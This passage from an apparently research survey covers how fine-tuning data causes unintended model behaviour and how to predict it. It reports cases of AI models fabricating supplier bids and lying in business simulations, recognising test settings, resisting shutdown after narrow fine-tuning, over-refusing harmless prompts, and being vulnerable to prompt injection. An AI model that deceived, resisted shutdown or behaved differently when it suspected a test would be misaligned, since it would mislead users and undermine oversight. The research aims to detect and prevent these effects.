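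A simulation may also be a poor test of honesty if the model knows it is in a simulation. In UK AI Security Institute tests reported by Anthropic, Opus 4.8 distinguished real deployment data from synthetic copies of the same tasks 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critical reading, argues that Anthropic underestimates this awareness. A model might behave better because it suspects a test, which would make Opus 4.8 look more honest than it is. But it might also treat the simulation as a game, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *Claude Opus 4.8*, where he compares lying to a simulated supplier with lying in the board game Diplomacy.

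Anthropic's statement is still good evidence, because the company had access to the training and acted on its conclusion even though doing so visibly hurt its product. The component probably contributed to the dishonesty, but nobody outside the company can say whether it caused most of it or only a little.

### Whether the skill requires the side effect

A buyer can recognize a fraudulent invoice or refuse a bad price without deceiving anyone, so the trade-off between business skill and honesty probably comes from how the training taught the skill. Anthropic removed the business and adversarial training together, so its results don't show which part made the model dishonest or whether a smaller change would have been enough. For instance, a developer could keep the negotiation tasks and penalize false statements, though this would work only if the scoring caught most of them.

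The removal may also have caused problems outside business. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while working. Additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. Mowshowitz strongly suspects that the missing adversarial training is to blame, an inference Anthropic did not make, and argues that a model can't stay honest just by knowing little about deception. He was also puzzled that Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting attacks when it controlled a whole computer but not when it used a browser, which a general loss of wariness wouldn't easily explain.

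Anthropic said in May that it was working on training that would improve the model's business ability while keeping it ethical. Later results suggest this is difficult. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next Claude model as a step back toward the earlier, deceptive models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version of the simulation while fabricating supplier bids. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on its automated behavioral audit. A broad audit can evidently miss or underweight dishonesty that appears mainly when a model is trying to make money. It isn't publicly known whether either model received new business training.

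### Accidental patterns in Tülu 3

Outsiders can examine the causes of odd behavior much more closely in Tülu 3, because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which developed it, has published all of its training data. That data combines many separately made datasets. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues looked for cases where a model had learned to associate a behavior with an accidental feature of one such dataset.

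They first built SURF, a program that searches for failures in any model it can send prompts to. It starts with a description of the failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of prompt attributes, such as "The query is in Russian". In each round it draws up to five attributes at a time, and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. The model under test answers, and a judge model scores the failure from 0 to 100. The program keeps the prompts with the highest scores and gives each attribute $a$ the weight

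$$w(a)=\sum_{j}s_j\,\mathbf{1}[a\in A_j]$$

where $s_j$ is the score of the $j$-th prompt it kept and $A_j$ is the set of attributes used to write it. Attributes with a higher weight are more likely to appear in the next round, so the search concentrates on whatever has produced failures so far.

SURF found failures in every commercial model tested. In a search for unjustified refusals, all 75 prompts it returned for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and all 75 for GPT-5.1 produced one, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how easily the search finds failures, not how often users encounter them. The failures usually persisted when the wording changed slightly, but not always. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "No" all 20 times when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

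A second program, TURF, traces a failure back to the training data. A language model first lists ten attributes of every prompt and ten of every answer in the data, and TURF sorts similar prompt attributes into 25,000 groups. For a given failure, TURF identifies what was wrong with the answer, finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data, and counts how often each group of prompt attributes occurs alongside them. The most common group that also matches the prompt that led to the failure is the suspected trigger.

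For example, Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code in reply to formally worded questions that had nothing to do with coding. TURF found formal, elaborate wording in the prompts for 831 of the 1,000 closest matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset. The model also sometimes said that Ai2 had made other companies' models. Murray and colleagues traced this to 220 prompts about Tülu 3's own identity, about 0.02% of the 940,000 examples.

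These counts show only that a feature and a behavior occur together, so for some cases the researchers also changed the data and trained new models. In one case, Tülu 3 had learned to reject true claims after training on corrections of false ones. About 250 examples reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane, and the model had come to deny even that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples reduced the error, and so did adding true claims. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so unlike with Opus 4.8, a change to the data reduced the side effect and kept the skill.

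Later training doesn't reliably remove such patterns. In Tülu 3, preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some patterns and weakened others, but generally didn't eliminate them. The patterns that Murray and colleagues measured across model sizes appeared in all three versions, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

They can even distort measurements of ability. When Murray and colleagues reworded 1,500 logic questions to resemble the data-extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training data, which expect short answers, the model's responses became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The rewording barely affected Qwen2-7B, which was trained differently, so the questions had probably not become much harder.

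Murray and colleagues could trace causes only in Tülu 3, because the makers of the commercial models keep their training data private. Haiku's trouble with sums may well have a similar origin, but the only support for this is the analogy with Tülu 3.

### Production cases compared with experiments

Researchers built many of the laboratory datasets to produce a side effect. Ye and colleagues searched for theirs automatically, and other researchers chose the obsolete bird names to see what would happen. But Anthropic wanted a model that was good at business, and Ai2 wanted one that would correct false claims. Their cases are evidence that side effects also arise by accident, in large models and when the data is mixed with many other kinds of training data. This answers the objection that such effects appear only in small experiments with artificial data.

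The controls for Opus 4.7 are much weaker, however. Domingues and colleagues could attribute misalignment to bad answers because they also trained the same models on good answers to the same prompts. Anthropic has published no such comparison for Opus 4.7. Tülu 3 falls between the two because it is a complete chat model and others can alter its public data and train on it, although the new training runs didn't repeat its reinforcement learning. These cases also don't show how common accidental side effects are, because the public learns only of those that a developer notices and discloses.

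The two cases also differ in what a reviewer could have found beforehand. Someone reading Tülu 3's coding examples one at a time would have had no reason to object to "elucidate", but counting how often each word occurs in each dataset would have shown that it was concentrated in one of them. However, thousands of words and formats are unevenly spread across datasets, and most are probably harmless. TURF can pick out the important ones because it starts from a failure that has already happened. For Opus 4.7, a reviewer would have needed to examine what the scoring rules rewarded, and perhaps to sample the model's negotiations during training.

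## Whether people and language models can predict the effect by reading

Anthropic has not published what anyone expected the business training to do before Opus 4.7 received it, so that case can't show how well reading the material would have predicted the effect. To measure that, researchers need many datasets with known effects and readers who don't know those effects. In 2026 Ye and colleagues, at the research organization Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, released a collection of 6,575 datasets, which is large enough for such a test. Earlier work had produced only dozens of datasets with surprising side effects, nearly all built by hand or found by accident.

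### The collection and its scores

Each dataset has about 150 prompts with answers, and training on it makes Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, show one of eight target behaviors more often. Four are safety behaviors, namely recommending self-harm, encouraging drunk driving, threatening the user, and resisting shutdown. The other four are speaking as if from the 19th century, becoming distressed when criticized, favoring academic careers over industry, and siding with a superior alien civilization against humanity.

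One of the self-harm datasets starts with ordinary answers to questions about how to thicken a beef stew, how to connect a printer to Wi-Fi and who designed the Hagia Sophia. After training on it, the model told a user who asked about cutting themselves "just this once" that this was generally fine. Three language models had each tried to pick this dataset's target behavior from the list of eight, and all three got it wrong. However, only 5 of the fine-tuned model's 80 test answers showed any sign of the behavior.

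Ye and colleagues score every dataset in three ways. The first is elicitation, the strength of the side effect. For each behavior $B$ they wrote a set $P_B$ of 75 to 96 test prompts, most of which don't mention the behavior. For drunk driving, 48 of the 80 prompts ask about things like enjoying a commute or planning a night out, so the model has to bring up drinking and driving itself. Claude Opus 4.8 then judges how clearly each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ shows the behavior, with a score $J_B(x,y)$ of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. The elicitation score is the average,

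$$E_B(M_D)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in P_B,\;y\sim M_D(x)}\big[J_B(x,y)\big]$$

The collection includes a dataset if this average is above the 95% confidence interval for the untrained model and at least three answers show some sign of the behavior.

For naturalness, another language model compares two datasets with the same target behavior and decides which looks more like real training data for a general assistant. Single verdicts are unreliable. Among pairs where the judge had a clear preference in both orders, swapping the order reversed the preference 42% of the time. Ye and colleagues therefore put each dataset through 16 comparisons and turn the results into a rating like those used in chess. The rating assumes that a dataset of strength $s_i$ beats one of strength $s_j$ with probability

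$$\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

and 400 points more means ten times the strength. Many of the datasets rate as high as a sample of Tülu 3's ordinary training data. The insecure code from the original emergent misalignment experiment usually rates far lower.

Surprisingness measures how badly language models predict the effect from the data. In the multiple-choice version, three models from the GPT-5.6 family each read the whole dataset and picked one of the eight behaviors. All three were wrong for 20% of the datasets. In the open-ended version, Claude Opus 4.8 listed up to four effects it expected, without seeing any options, and a judge compared them with the target. Its best guess fully matched the target for 19% of the datasets, partly matched it for 37%, and matched it weakly or not at all for 44%.

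The open-ended version is closer to a real review, because a developer doesn't normally have a list of eight behaviors that includes the right one.

### How well researchers did

These scores all come from language models, so Ye and colleagues also tested people. They recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, most at PhD level, and gave each nine datasets to read. One was an attention check that openly displayed its behavior. Four participants failed the check, which left 21 people and 168 predictions about 64 datasets.

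Participants first saw ten rows of a dataset and could open the rest, search them and take notes. After at least 45 seconds, the eight behaviors appeared in random order, and participants chose one and stated their confidence. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on a dataset and opened more rows in 35% of trials.

After the study, Ye and colleagues found that most datasets cause more than one of the eight behaviors, so a prediction could miss the target and still be true. They trained two new models on each of the 64 datasets and tested the models for all eight behaviors. If both models showed a behavior, they counted it as a correct answer along with the target. Every dataset caused at least one behavior besides its target, and random guessing was correct about half the time under this scoring.

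| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Always "resists shutdown" | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target behavior only | 12.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 57% |
| Any behavior the dataset causes | 49.6% | at least 67% | 62.5% | 86% |

The researchers beat random guessing by 8 points under the narrow rule and 13 under the wide one. The 95% intervals for these margins are about 14 points wide, so the researchers probably learned a little from the data. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, so they also had some sense of when they knew the answer. They rated most of their predictions as an "educated guess".

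The table's third column is calculated from the published counts. At least 43 of the 64 datasets make the model resist shutdown more often, so a person who always gave that answer, without reading the datasets, would have scored slightly higher than the researchers under the wide rule. The participants had no way of knowing this, but a score under the wide rule can still reflect knowledge of what fine-tuning commonly does as well as skill at reading a particular dataset.

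The researchers had more trouble predicting the effects of more natural data. They scored 22 points above chance on the least natural third of the datasets, but only 7 points above chance on the most natural third. They also did worse on the datasets where the language models had done worse. On the open-ended measure, their margin over chance fell from 27 points for the least surprising datasets to 8 for the most surprising. After learning the right answers, they rated the effects of the harder datasets as somewhat more surprising, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

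The language model's naturalness ratings matched participants' judgments reasonably well. When participants compared pairs of datasets, they agreed with the model's ratings 54% of the time, disagreed 23% of the time and otherwise called the pair equal. The 7-point margin is therefore probably the best guide to reviewing real training data, which is natural by definition, although it is based on only about a third of the 168 predictions.

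### What is behind the model's 86%

GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason for as long as possible, made three predictions for each of the 64 datasets, 192 in all. It named the target in 110 predictions. Of the other 82, 64 were "resists shutdown", and 44 of those counted as correct because the dataset did have that effect. Only 12 correct predictions named a behavior other than the target or resisting shutdown.

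The model's success rate of 44 in 64 (69%) is about what it would have got by predicting resistance to shutdown for datasets chosen at random, so these predictions are no evidence that it could tell which datasets cause that behavior. Ye and colleagues suspect that the effect is common because fine-tuning makes the small model more willing to engage with questions about being shut down, which it had often answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. If so, many of the answers counted as correct describe a general effect of fine-tuning on small datasets. The researchers' 70 correct answers that missed the target were spread over seven behaviors, none of which made up more than a third.

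The 57% is the better measure of what the model could tell from the data, and it is well above the 12.5% expected from guessing and the researchers' 20.8%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the language models received every row and the researchers usually looked at ten. But the researchers could have read more, and in practice a person reviewing a large dataset also has to work from a sample.

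The model's score also depends on the choice of datasets. For each behavior, Ye and colleagues grouped datasets by how many of the three GPT-5.6 models had identified them (none, one, two or all three) and took two from each group. This selection fixed those models' average on the target at 50%, and one of them was GPT-5.6 Sol with less time to reason. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to how often the model would be right on a different mix of datasets. The gap between the model and the researchers is more informative because both judged the same 64 datasets.

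More capable models predict the effect better for some kinds of dataset but not others. Across the collection, the most expensive of the three GPT-5.6 models was the most accurate on datasets whose answers were written by a model with the target trait. The cheaper models were more accurate on datasets made by the two methods that search for effective data directly.

### Effects that carry over to other models

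The researchers and language models had to predict an effect on Qwen3-1.7B. If the effects depended on peculiarities of that model, they would be hard to predict from the data alone. To test whether they did, Ye and colleagues trained five other models on every dataset: Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion.

Seventy-two percent of the datasets raised their target behavior in all five models, with the share ranging from 55% for drunk driving to 85% for the 19th-century persona. In Qwen3-14B, which is about eight times the size of the original model, 82% of the datasets raised their target behavior. Ye and colleagues conclude that the side effects are largely properties of the data, which makes it reasonable to try to predict them from the data alone.

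The conclusion is plausible for these models, but it covers only whether an effect appears, not how large it is. Domingues and colleagues found that the same data can shift one model a great deal and another hardly at all, so a reader who correctly expects an effect may still not know whether it matters. The transfer test also had a low threshold, since a dataset passed if the trained model scored above the range for the same model without fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary data meets this threshold for some behaviors, so part of the agreement between models may come from effects that almost any fine-tuning has.

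Datasets with surprising effects also transferred to other models less often. Of the datasets whose effects all three GPT-5.6 models predicted correctly, 84% worked in all five other models, compared with 53% of those that none predicted correctly. The effects that readers miss may depend more on the particular model, or they may be weaker and harder to detect in any model. Either way, the data is the least reliable guide for the datasets where a developer most needs a prediction.

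### How far the results apply to ordinary data

Ye and colleagues searched for datasets whose effects readers would miss. Their main search method favored datasets that language models rated as harmless, natural and unlikely to cause the target behavior. The accuracy figures therefore come from hard cases, and the effects of a typical customer-service or coding dataset may be easier to predict. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic stress test in October also found harmless-looking data that passed a production-like monitor and still caused a model trained on it to misbehave.

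The study's task was easier than a real review in other ways too. A person can read 150 rows in an afternoon, but not the 940,000 examples in Tülu 3's training data. Participants also knew that every dataset had a side effect, so the study can't measure how often they would have flagged a safe one.

Many of the effects are small. Among candidates from the main search method, the average elicitation score was 0.16 to 0.22 for five of the behaviors, but only 0.01 to 0.04 for self-harm, threats and the 19th-century persona. An average of 0.04 can come from a few striking answers among 80 normal ones. An effect this small could matter a great deal in a product with millions of users, but it is hard to predict or even measure.

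Some effects don't reappear when someone repeats the training. Ye and colleagues have since released an extended version of the collection with 18 behaviors and a stricter test. A dataset now passes only if the model trained on it scores higher than the untrained model and at least three standard deviations above the average of 40 models trained on random samples of ordinary Tülu 3 data. They retrained Qwen3-1.7B on 540 of the datasets that had passed, and only 66% passed again. The old and new scores were closely correlated (0.96), and most of the failures were datasets with weak effects close to the threshold. Even someone who had already trained a model on such a dataset would often be wrong about the next run, so a person or model that only reads the data can't be expected to do better.

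The same 540 datasets show how seldom a side effect comes alone. Of those that reproduced their target behavior, 96% caused at least one other, and the average was four others. Resistance to shutdown, agreement with users' delusions and enthusiasm for faster AI development each appeared with more than half of the datasets, whatever the target. (Without these three, 84% of the datasets still caused at least one other behavior.)

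These extra effects make the data look somewhat more surprising than it is. All three GPT-5.6 models missed the target on 44% of the same 540 datasets. If any real effect counts as correct, the share falls to 28%. Most of the difference comes from the very common behaviors. When those don't count, the models' wrong answers matched a real effect no more often than random wrong answers would.

### Predicting whether there will be an effect

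A developer usually has to decide whether a dataset will have a harmful side effect at all. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this decision and trained systems to make it. Each question names a model, a dataset and a kind of misbehavior, such as deception or sycophancy, and asks for the probability that fine-tuning the model on that dataset will make the misbehavior more common. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior.

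Ten of the datasets contain a subtle flaw in a single subject. In one, the assistant answers finance questions with confident forecasts and hides its uncertainty. In another, it gives deliberately shallow help with code. GPT-5, acting as a safety monitor, found nothing unsafe in any of the answers. Six other datasets contain checked, accurate answers on subjects like astronomy and law. The last sixteen are samples of real training conversations, most of them with 10%, 25% or 50% flawed examples mixed in. A careful expert could object to a false forecast or shallow coding help, so the flawed data is not harmless in the way that old bird names are. The benchmark mostly tests whether a reader can predict how far a visible but mild fault will spread.

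To measure each kind of misbehavior, Chen and colleagues gave the models 200 multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each, and sampled 20 answers per question. They count an effect only if the rise is statistically significant and also larger than harmless fine-tuning would explain. For the second condition they trained each model on the six accurate datasets and recorded the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the resulting changes. The rise $\Delta$ in the share of misaligned answers then has to satisfy

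$$\Delta>\hat\mu+K\hat\sigma$$

where they chose $K$ for each model to keep false positives on harmless data at or below 5%. This removes much of the general effect of fine-tuning that complicates the results on resistance to shutdown.

The test used the five most capable models together with datasets that the trained forecasters had not seen. In 95 of its 426 questions (22%), the training had the effect. Chen and colleagues report the AUROC, the probability that a forecaster scores a randomly chosen case with the effect higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

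| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Each model predicting its own behavior | 0.448 |
| 17 leading models, given the question and 100 rows | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| How common the misbehavior usually is, and nothing else | 0.713 |
| Leading models also shown how weaker models turned out | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Language-model reading combined with a regression | 0.801 |

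Prompted models predicted the effect poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time when half the cases had an effect, which is no better than chance. In the earlier study by Ye and colleagues, it had picked the target from eight options in 57% of its predictions. The tasks differ in many ways, but probably the most important difference is that the model knew there was an effect in the earlier study, whereas here it had to judge whether the effect was strong enough to change the fine-tuned model. Language models seem better at predicting the direction of an effect from reading the data than at predicting its size. Showing them more of the data didn't help either. Two of the models made their best forecasts with 100 rows and slightly worse ones with 200 or 350.

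Fine-tuning the open model on more than 3,000 earlier outcomes raised its score from 0.553 to 0.682. A version trained to reason before answering scored only 0.542. This is weak evidence against reasoning, because Chen and colleagues kept only the reasoning that had led to accurate forecasts. The original model rarely foresaw real effects, so the training data contained few examples of correct warnings.

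### What reading the data adds

The most accurate system divides the task. GPT-5 searches and samples the full 1,000 rows and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. Another model reads the report with some of the rows and scores how coherently the data pushes towards each kind of misbehavior. A logistic regression, fitted to the outcomes for weaker models, combines this reading with other information:

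$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-1.97+0.96\,\alpha-0.50\,\gamma+2.40\,B-0.19\,b$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of an effect, $\alpha$ is how often this misbehavior emerged in earlier training runs, $\gamma$ is the reader's score for this misbehavior, $B$ is the reader's highest score for any misbehavior, and $b$ is how often the model already misbehaved this way before training. $\alpha$, $\gamma$, $B$ and $b$ are standardized.

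The large weight on $B$ means that a dataset with a strong push in any bad direction is likely to cause other kinds of misbehavior too, as in emergent misalignment. The negative weight on $\gamma$ has no real meaning, because $\gamma$ and $B$ are almost equal across the data, and the system does just as well without $\gamma$.

Much of the accuracy comes from knowing which kinds of misbehavior are common. When Chen and colleagues removed both scores that depend on reading the data, the AUROC fell only from 0.797 to 0.736, which is still higher than any of the 17 prompted models scored by reading the dataset. (The complete system scores 0.797 here instead of 0.801 because the researchers fitted it on slightly less data for this comparison.)

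Knowing how often a kind of misbehavior usually occurs can't help a developer choose between two datasets, because the frequency is the same for both. A forecaster that relies only on the usual frequency of deception does no better than chance at predicting which dataset will make a model deceptive. For questions about a single kind of misbehavior, reading the data raised the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.800. This is the best evidence so far that an automated reader can learn something useful from the examples before anyone trains on them.

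The system is still far from a dependable check. It was right 69.7% of the time when half the cases had an effect. If it missed effects and raised false alarms at the same rate, and 22% of real cases had an effect, only about 40% of its warnings would be correct. A developer could use the warnings to decide which datasets to test first, but rejecting every flagged dataset would throw away a lot of good data.

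The system also uses little information about the model whose outcome it forecasts. Three of its four inputs are the same for every model, and the fourth hardly affects the forecast. But in the benchmark's training runs, differences between datasets explained 33% of the variation in outcomes, differences between models explained 19%, and particular combinations of dataset and model explained up to 40%, some of which is measurement noise. A forecast based on the text can't account for how a particular model will respond, which is the reason to try methods that use the model's activations or gradients.

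Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean data. They started with 1,000 ordinary conversations that had passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data, and had a language model, guided by the forecasts, remove problematic rows. On the multiple-choice questions, the four models they trained on the cleaned data became less misaligned than models trained on all of it. Removing the same number of rows at random gave mixed results by comparison, so the forecasts may not account for all of the improvement. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the measured rise in misbehavior was 0.09 with cleaning and 0.13 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. The forecasters learned from multiple-choice answers on datasets of 1,000 examples, and their accuracy may not carry over to open conversation or much larger training runs.

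## Predicting the effect from the model's internal response to the data

Researchers can account for the particular model by running the examples through it before training. He and colleagues did this to rank harmless examples by their similarity to harmful ones. Later methods try to predict other behaviors too, and one of them describes a dataset without being told which behavior to look for.

### Adding the dataset's average to the model

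Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call the task of predicting unintended behavior before training Data2Behavior. Their method runs each of the $n$ training examples through the original model and records the activations $h_i^{(l)}$ at the last token, for every layer $l$. The average serves as a summary of the dataset:

$$\bar h^{(l)}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{(l)}$$

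They then ask the original model test questions, such as what its favorite animal is, and add a scaled copy of this average to its activations $a^{(l)}$ while it answers:

$$\tilde a^{(l)}=a^{(l)}+\alpha\,\bar h^{(l)}$$

The prediction is the share of these altered answers that show the behavior. The method is a form of steering, but the direction comes from the training data rather than from examples chosen to show a trait.

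This method assumes that fine-tuning would shift the model's activations on unrelated questions in roughly the direction of the data's average. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect support for this, having found that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations on training and test prompts in fairly similar directions. But the average also contains everything else the examples share, such as language and format, and fine-tuning doesn't necessarily push the model towards those.

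The main test used four datasets written by models with a hidden preference, for pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City. People and language models had filtered out anything that seemed related to the preference. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
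| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the method reliably captures the direction and size of the change. Their table supports this for pandas and the UK. For Reagan, the method predicted the right direction but less than half of the rise. For New York, it predicted the wrong direction. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, it predicted a rate of 23.2% for pandas, but the actual rate was 63.4%.

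They acknowledge New York as an anomaly. Training on ordinary data without the hidden preference also lowered the rate there, to 0.8%, so the drop was probably a general effect of the fine-tuning. The method predicted no notable change from the ordinary data either.

How they chose the scale $\alpha$ is a bigger problem. They tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer who hasn't yet trained the model can't know which result is best. Their appendix gives a more usable rule, which is to take the strongest expression of the behavior before the answers become incoherent. However, the search includes a scale of 0, which leaves the model unchanged, so this rule will almost never predict that the behavior weakens. They also counted any predicted shift below a threshold as zero, and the threshold varied by model and task, so the zeros they report for ordinary data depend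 partly on where they set it.

A better choice of scale wouldn't have fixed the Reagan prediction. In a separate test that varied the number of examples, the rate peaked at about 21% at a scale of 2, and the model began to produce nonsense at a scale of 3. Four training examples worked about as well as 256, but every example in the dataset came from the biased model, so any four would carry the signal. Wang and colleagues left mixtures of biased and ordinary data to future work.

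They also tried to predict harmful compliance, using 200 attack prompts. Qwen3-14B complied with 40.75% before training.

| Training data | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions on safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions on other topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

All four predictions have the right direction, but a guess that any fine-tuning slightly weakens refusals would also have been right each time. The actual changes are only one to seven points. For the instructions on safety topics, subtracting the average raised the rate to 48.0%, slightly more than adding it did, so the predicted rise is weak evidence about the direction of that dataset's effect.

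### Measuring the data against a named trait

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) begins with a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, instead of a dataset. The researchers collect answers that show the trait and answers to the same questions that don't, and subtract the average activations of the second set from those of the first. The result is a direction $v$ for the trait. To score a training example with prompt $x$ and target answer $y$, they compare the target with the model's own answer $y'$:

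$$s(x,y)=v^{\top}\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

This score measures how much the answer in the training data differs from the model's own answer along a single trait. If the model would already have answered in much the same way, the score is near zero, however unpleasant the text is. Reviewers can use the highest scores to find individual examples to inspect, and the average score over a dataset indicates how strongly it pushes the model towards the trait.

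Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive this score from influence functions, an older and more expensive way of estimating how much each training example contributes to a behavior. Their own version measures the contribution to a trait direction:

$$\mathcal I_v(z)=\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\rm test})^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\mathcal L(z)$$

Here $f_v(x_{\rm test})$ is how strongly a test prompt activates the trait direction $v$, $\mathcal L(z)$ is the training loss on example $z$, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. Ignoring the curvature and the way the weights connect the training and test prompts leaves only the alignment between $v$ and the gradient at the activations. Replacing that gradient with the difference between the target answer and the model's own answer gives the persona score. With these simplifications, the score takes little compute, but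 it no longer depends on the test prompt, so it can't predict which questions will bring out the trait.

For 1,000 examples, the full calculation took 1,170 seconds and the persona score took 142. Leaving the model's own answer out of the persona score cut the time to 57 seconds, but this version also gives high scores to examples that resemble what the model already does, and training on those would change little.

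To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues mixed good examples with an equal number of flawed ones, including insecure code, bad medical advice and faulty maths. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the mixtures, then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. Removing them substantially reduced the trait in every setting. The full calculation worked best, and the scores that need less compute often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. They also report competitive results when filtering a real post-training dataset for safety. Because the flaws in the mixtures were easy to see, these tests show that the scores can find bad examples quickly, but they are weaker evidence about data in which a reader finds nothing wrong.

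A dataset's average score is also hard to interpret on its own. *Where do LLM values come from* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) points out that a trait direction may have a generic component that almost any dataset would match. If it does, a positive score doesn't mean that the trait will increase. One remedy is to compare the score with those of datasets whose effects are known, but someone must first have trained the same model on those datasets.

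Trait directions are also useful during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes using a fixed set of them to detect emergent misalignment at successive checkpoints. This gives developers less warning than a prediction made before training, but it measures a change that has already happened.

### How training on one value affects others

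A developer who knows what a dataset is meant to teach may also want to know what else it will change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied this for 66 values from Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave. They found enough public data to assemble 4,000 preference pairs for each of 49 values. They trained four base models on one value at a time, using both DPO and supervised fine-tuning, then tested every trained model on all 66 values in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflict.

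Let $a$ be how well a model follows value $v_2$ before training on value $v_1$, from 0 to 1, and $a'$ how well it follows it afterwards. The effect of the first value on the second is

$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a'\ge a\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a'<a\end{cases}$$

For example, if training on one value raises adherence to another from 0.4 to 0.7, $G$ is 0.5, because half of the possible improvement has occurred.

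Liu and colleagues then tried to predict $G$ from how similar the two values look before this training. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the real effects, while the best methods based on activations reached 0.45. No similarity measure could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, but training on honesty may affect kindness differently than training on kindness affects honesty.

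The gap between 0.45 and 0.05 somewhat overstates the benefit of looking inside the model, because much of the problem with the descriptions is that they only name a value. When Liu and colleagues applied the same kind of text comparison to sample answers that followed or violated each value, it predicted much better than it had with the descriptions, though still significantly worse than the activations did.

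Even 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, but the similarities can also be useful for larger sets of values. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 64 random sets of six values, then inserted a response that violated the set into the conversation. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to their trained values (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the written descriptions didn't significantly predict this.

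The vectors come from general questions and answers about each value, not from the training data. A developer can therefore use them before collecting any data, but has to know which value the model will learn from it. The vectors would be little help with the obsolete bird names, where it is hard to tell that the model will learn anything besides bird names.

### Tests on a model's real training data

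Sun, Conmy and Engels applied similar measurements to the public training data of Olmo-3-7B. For the preference data, they subtracted each rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's and averaged the differences. They then compared this average with a direction for each of 265 values. Because the generic component makes a single score unreliable, they predicted only which values would rise more than others.

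*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short version of this work, reports a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes. It also reports that most of the change came from Olmo becoming less likely to refuse, as many of the values are connected with refusing. The method probably detected this one shift rather than 265 separate ones. That is still useful, because a developer would want to know that preference training was about to weaken refusals.

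Activations gave better predictions than text embeddings for preference training, but for supervised fine-tuning, an ordinary text-embedding model that used no information about Olmo did better. The narrow datasets were an exception. Training on buggy code reduced some safety-related values, and activations gave a moderate correlation with this effect. The text method couldn't predict it because it identified the data only as ordinary programming. Using 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions, which suggests that the relevant signal was spread widely through these datasets.

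The method failed on preference pairs meant to make a model more harmless. It predicted that Olmo would become safer because the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones, but Olmo became less safe. Even the preferred answers were much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. A reviewer who compared only the two answers in each pair would make the same mistake. The prediction must also account for the model's current behavior, for the same reason that the behavioral transition matters in supervised fine-tuning.

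Sun and colleagues call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive". Their method also doesn't estimate how large a change will be, so it couldn't distinguish a slight drift in values from the open misalignment that fine-tuning on bad medical advice produces.

### Risk scores for single examples

A developer who knows that refusals are the concern can ask specifically which examples will weaken them most. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang and colleagues (not the Data2Behavior group) answer this using the model's weights instead of its activations. They first make a safer version of the model by preference training on 10,000 pairs, and a harmful version by fine-tuning on unsafe answers. The weight changes that produce these versions give a safety direction and a danger direction, respectively.

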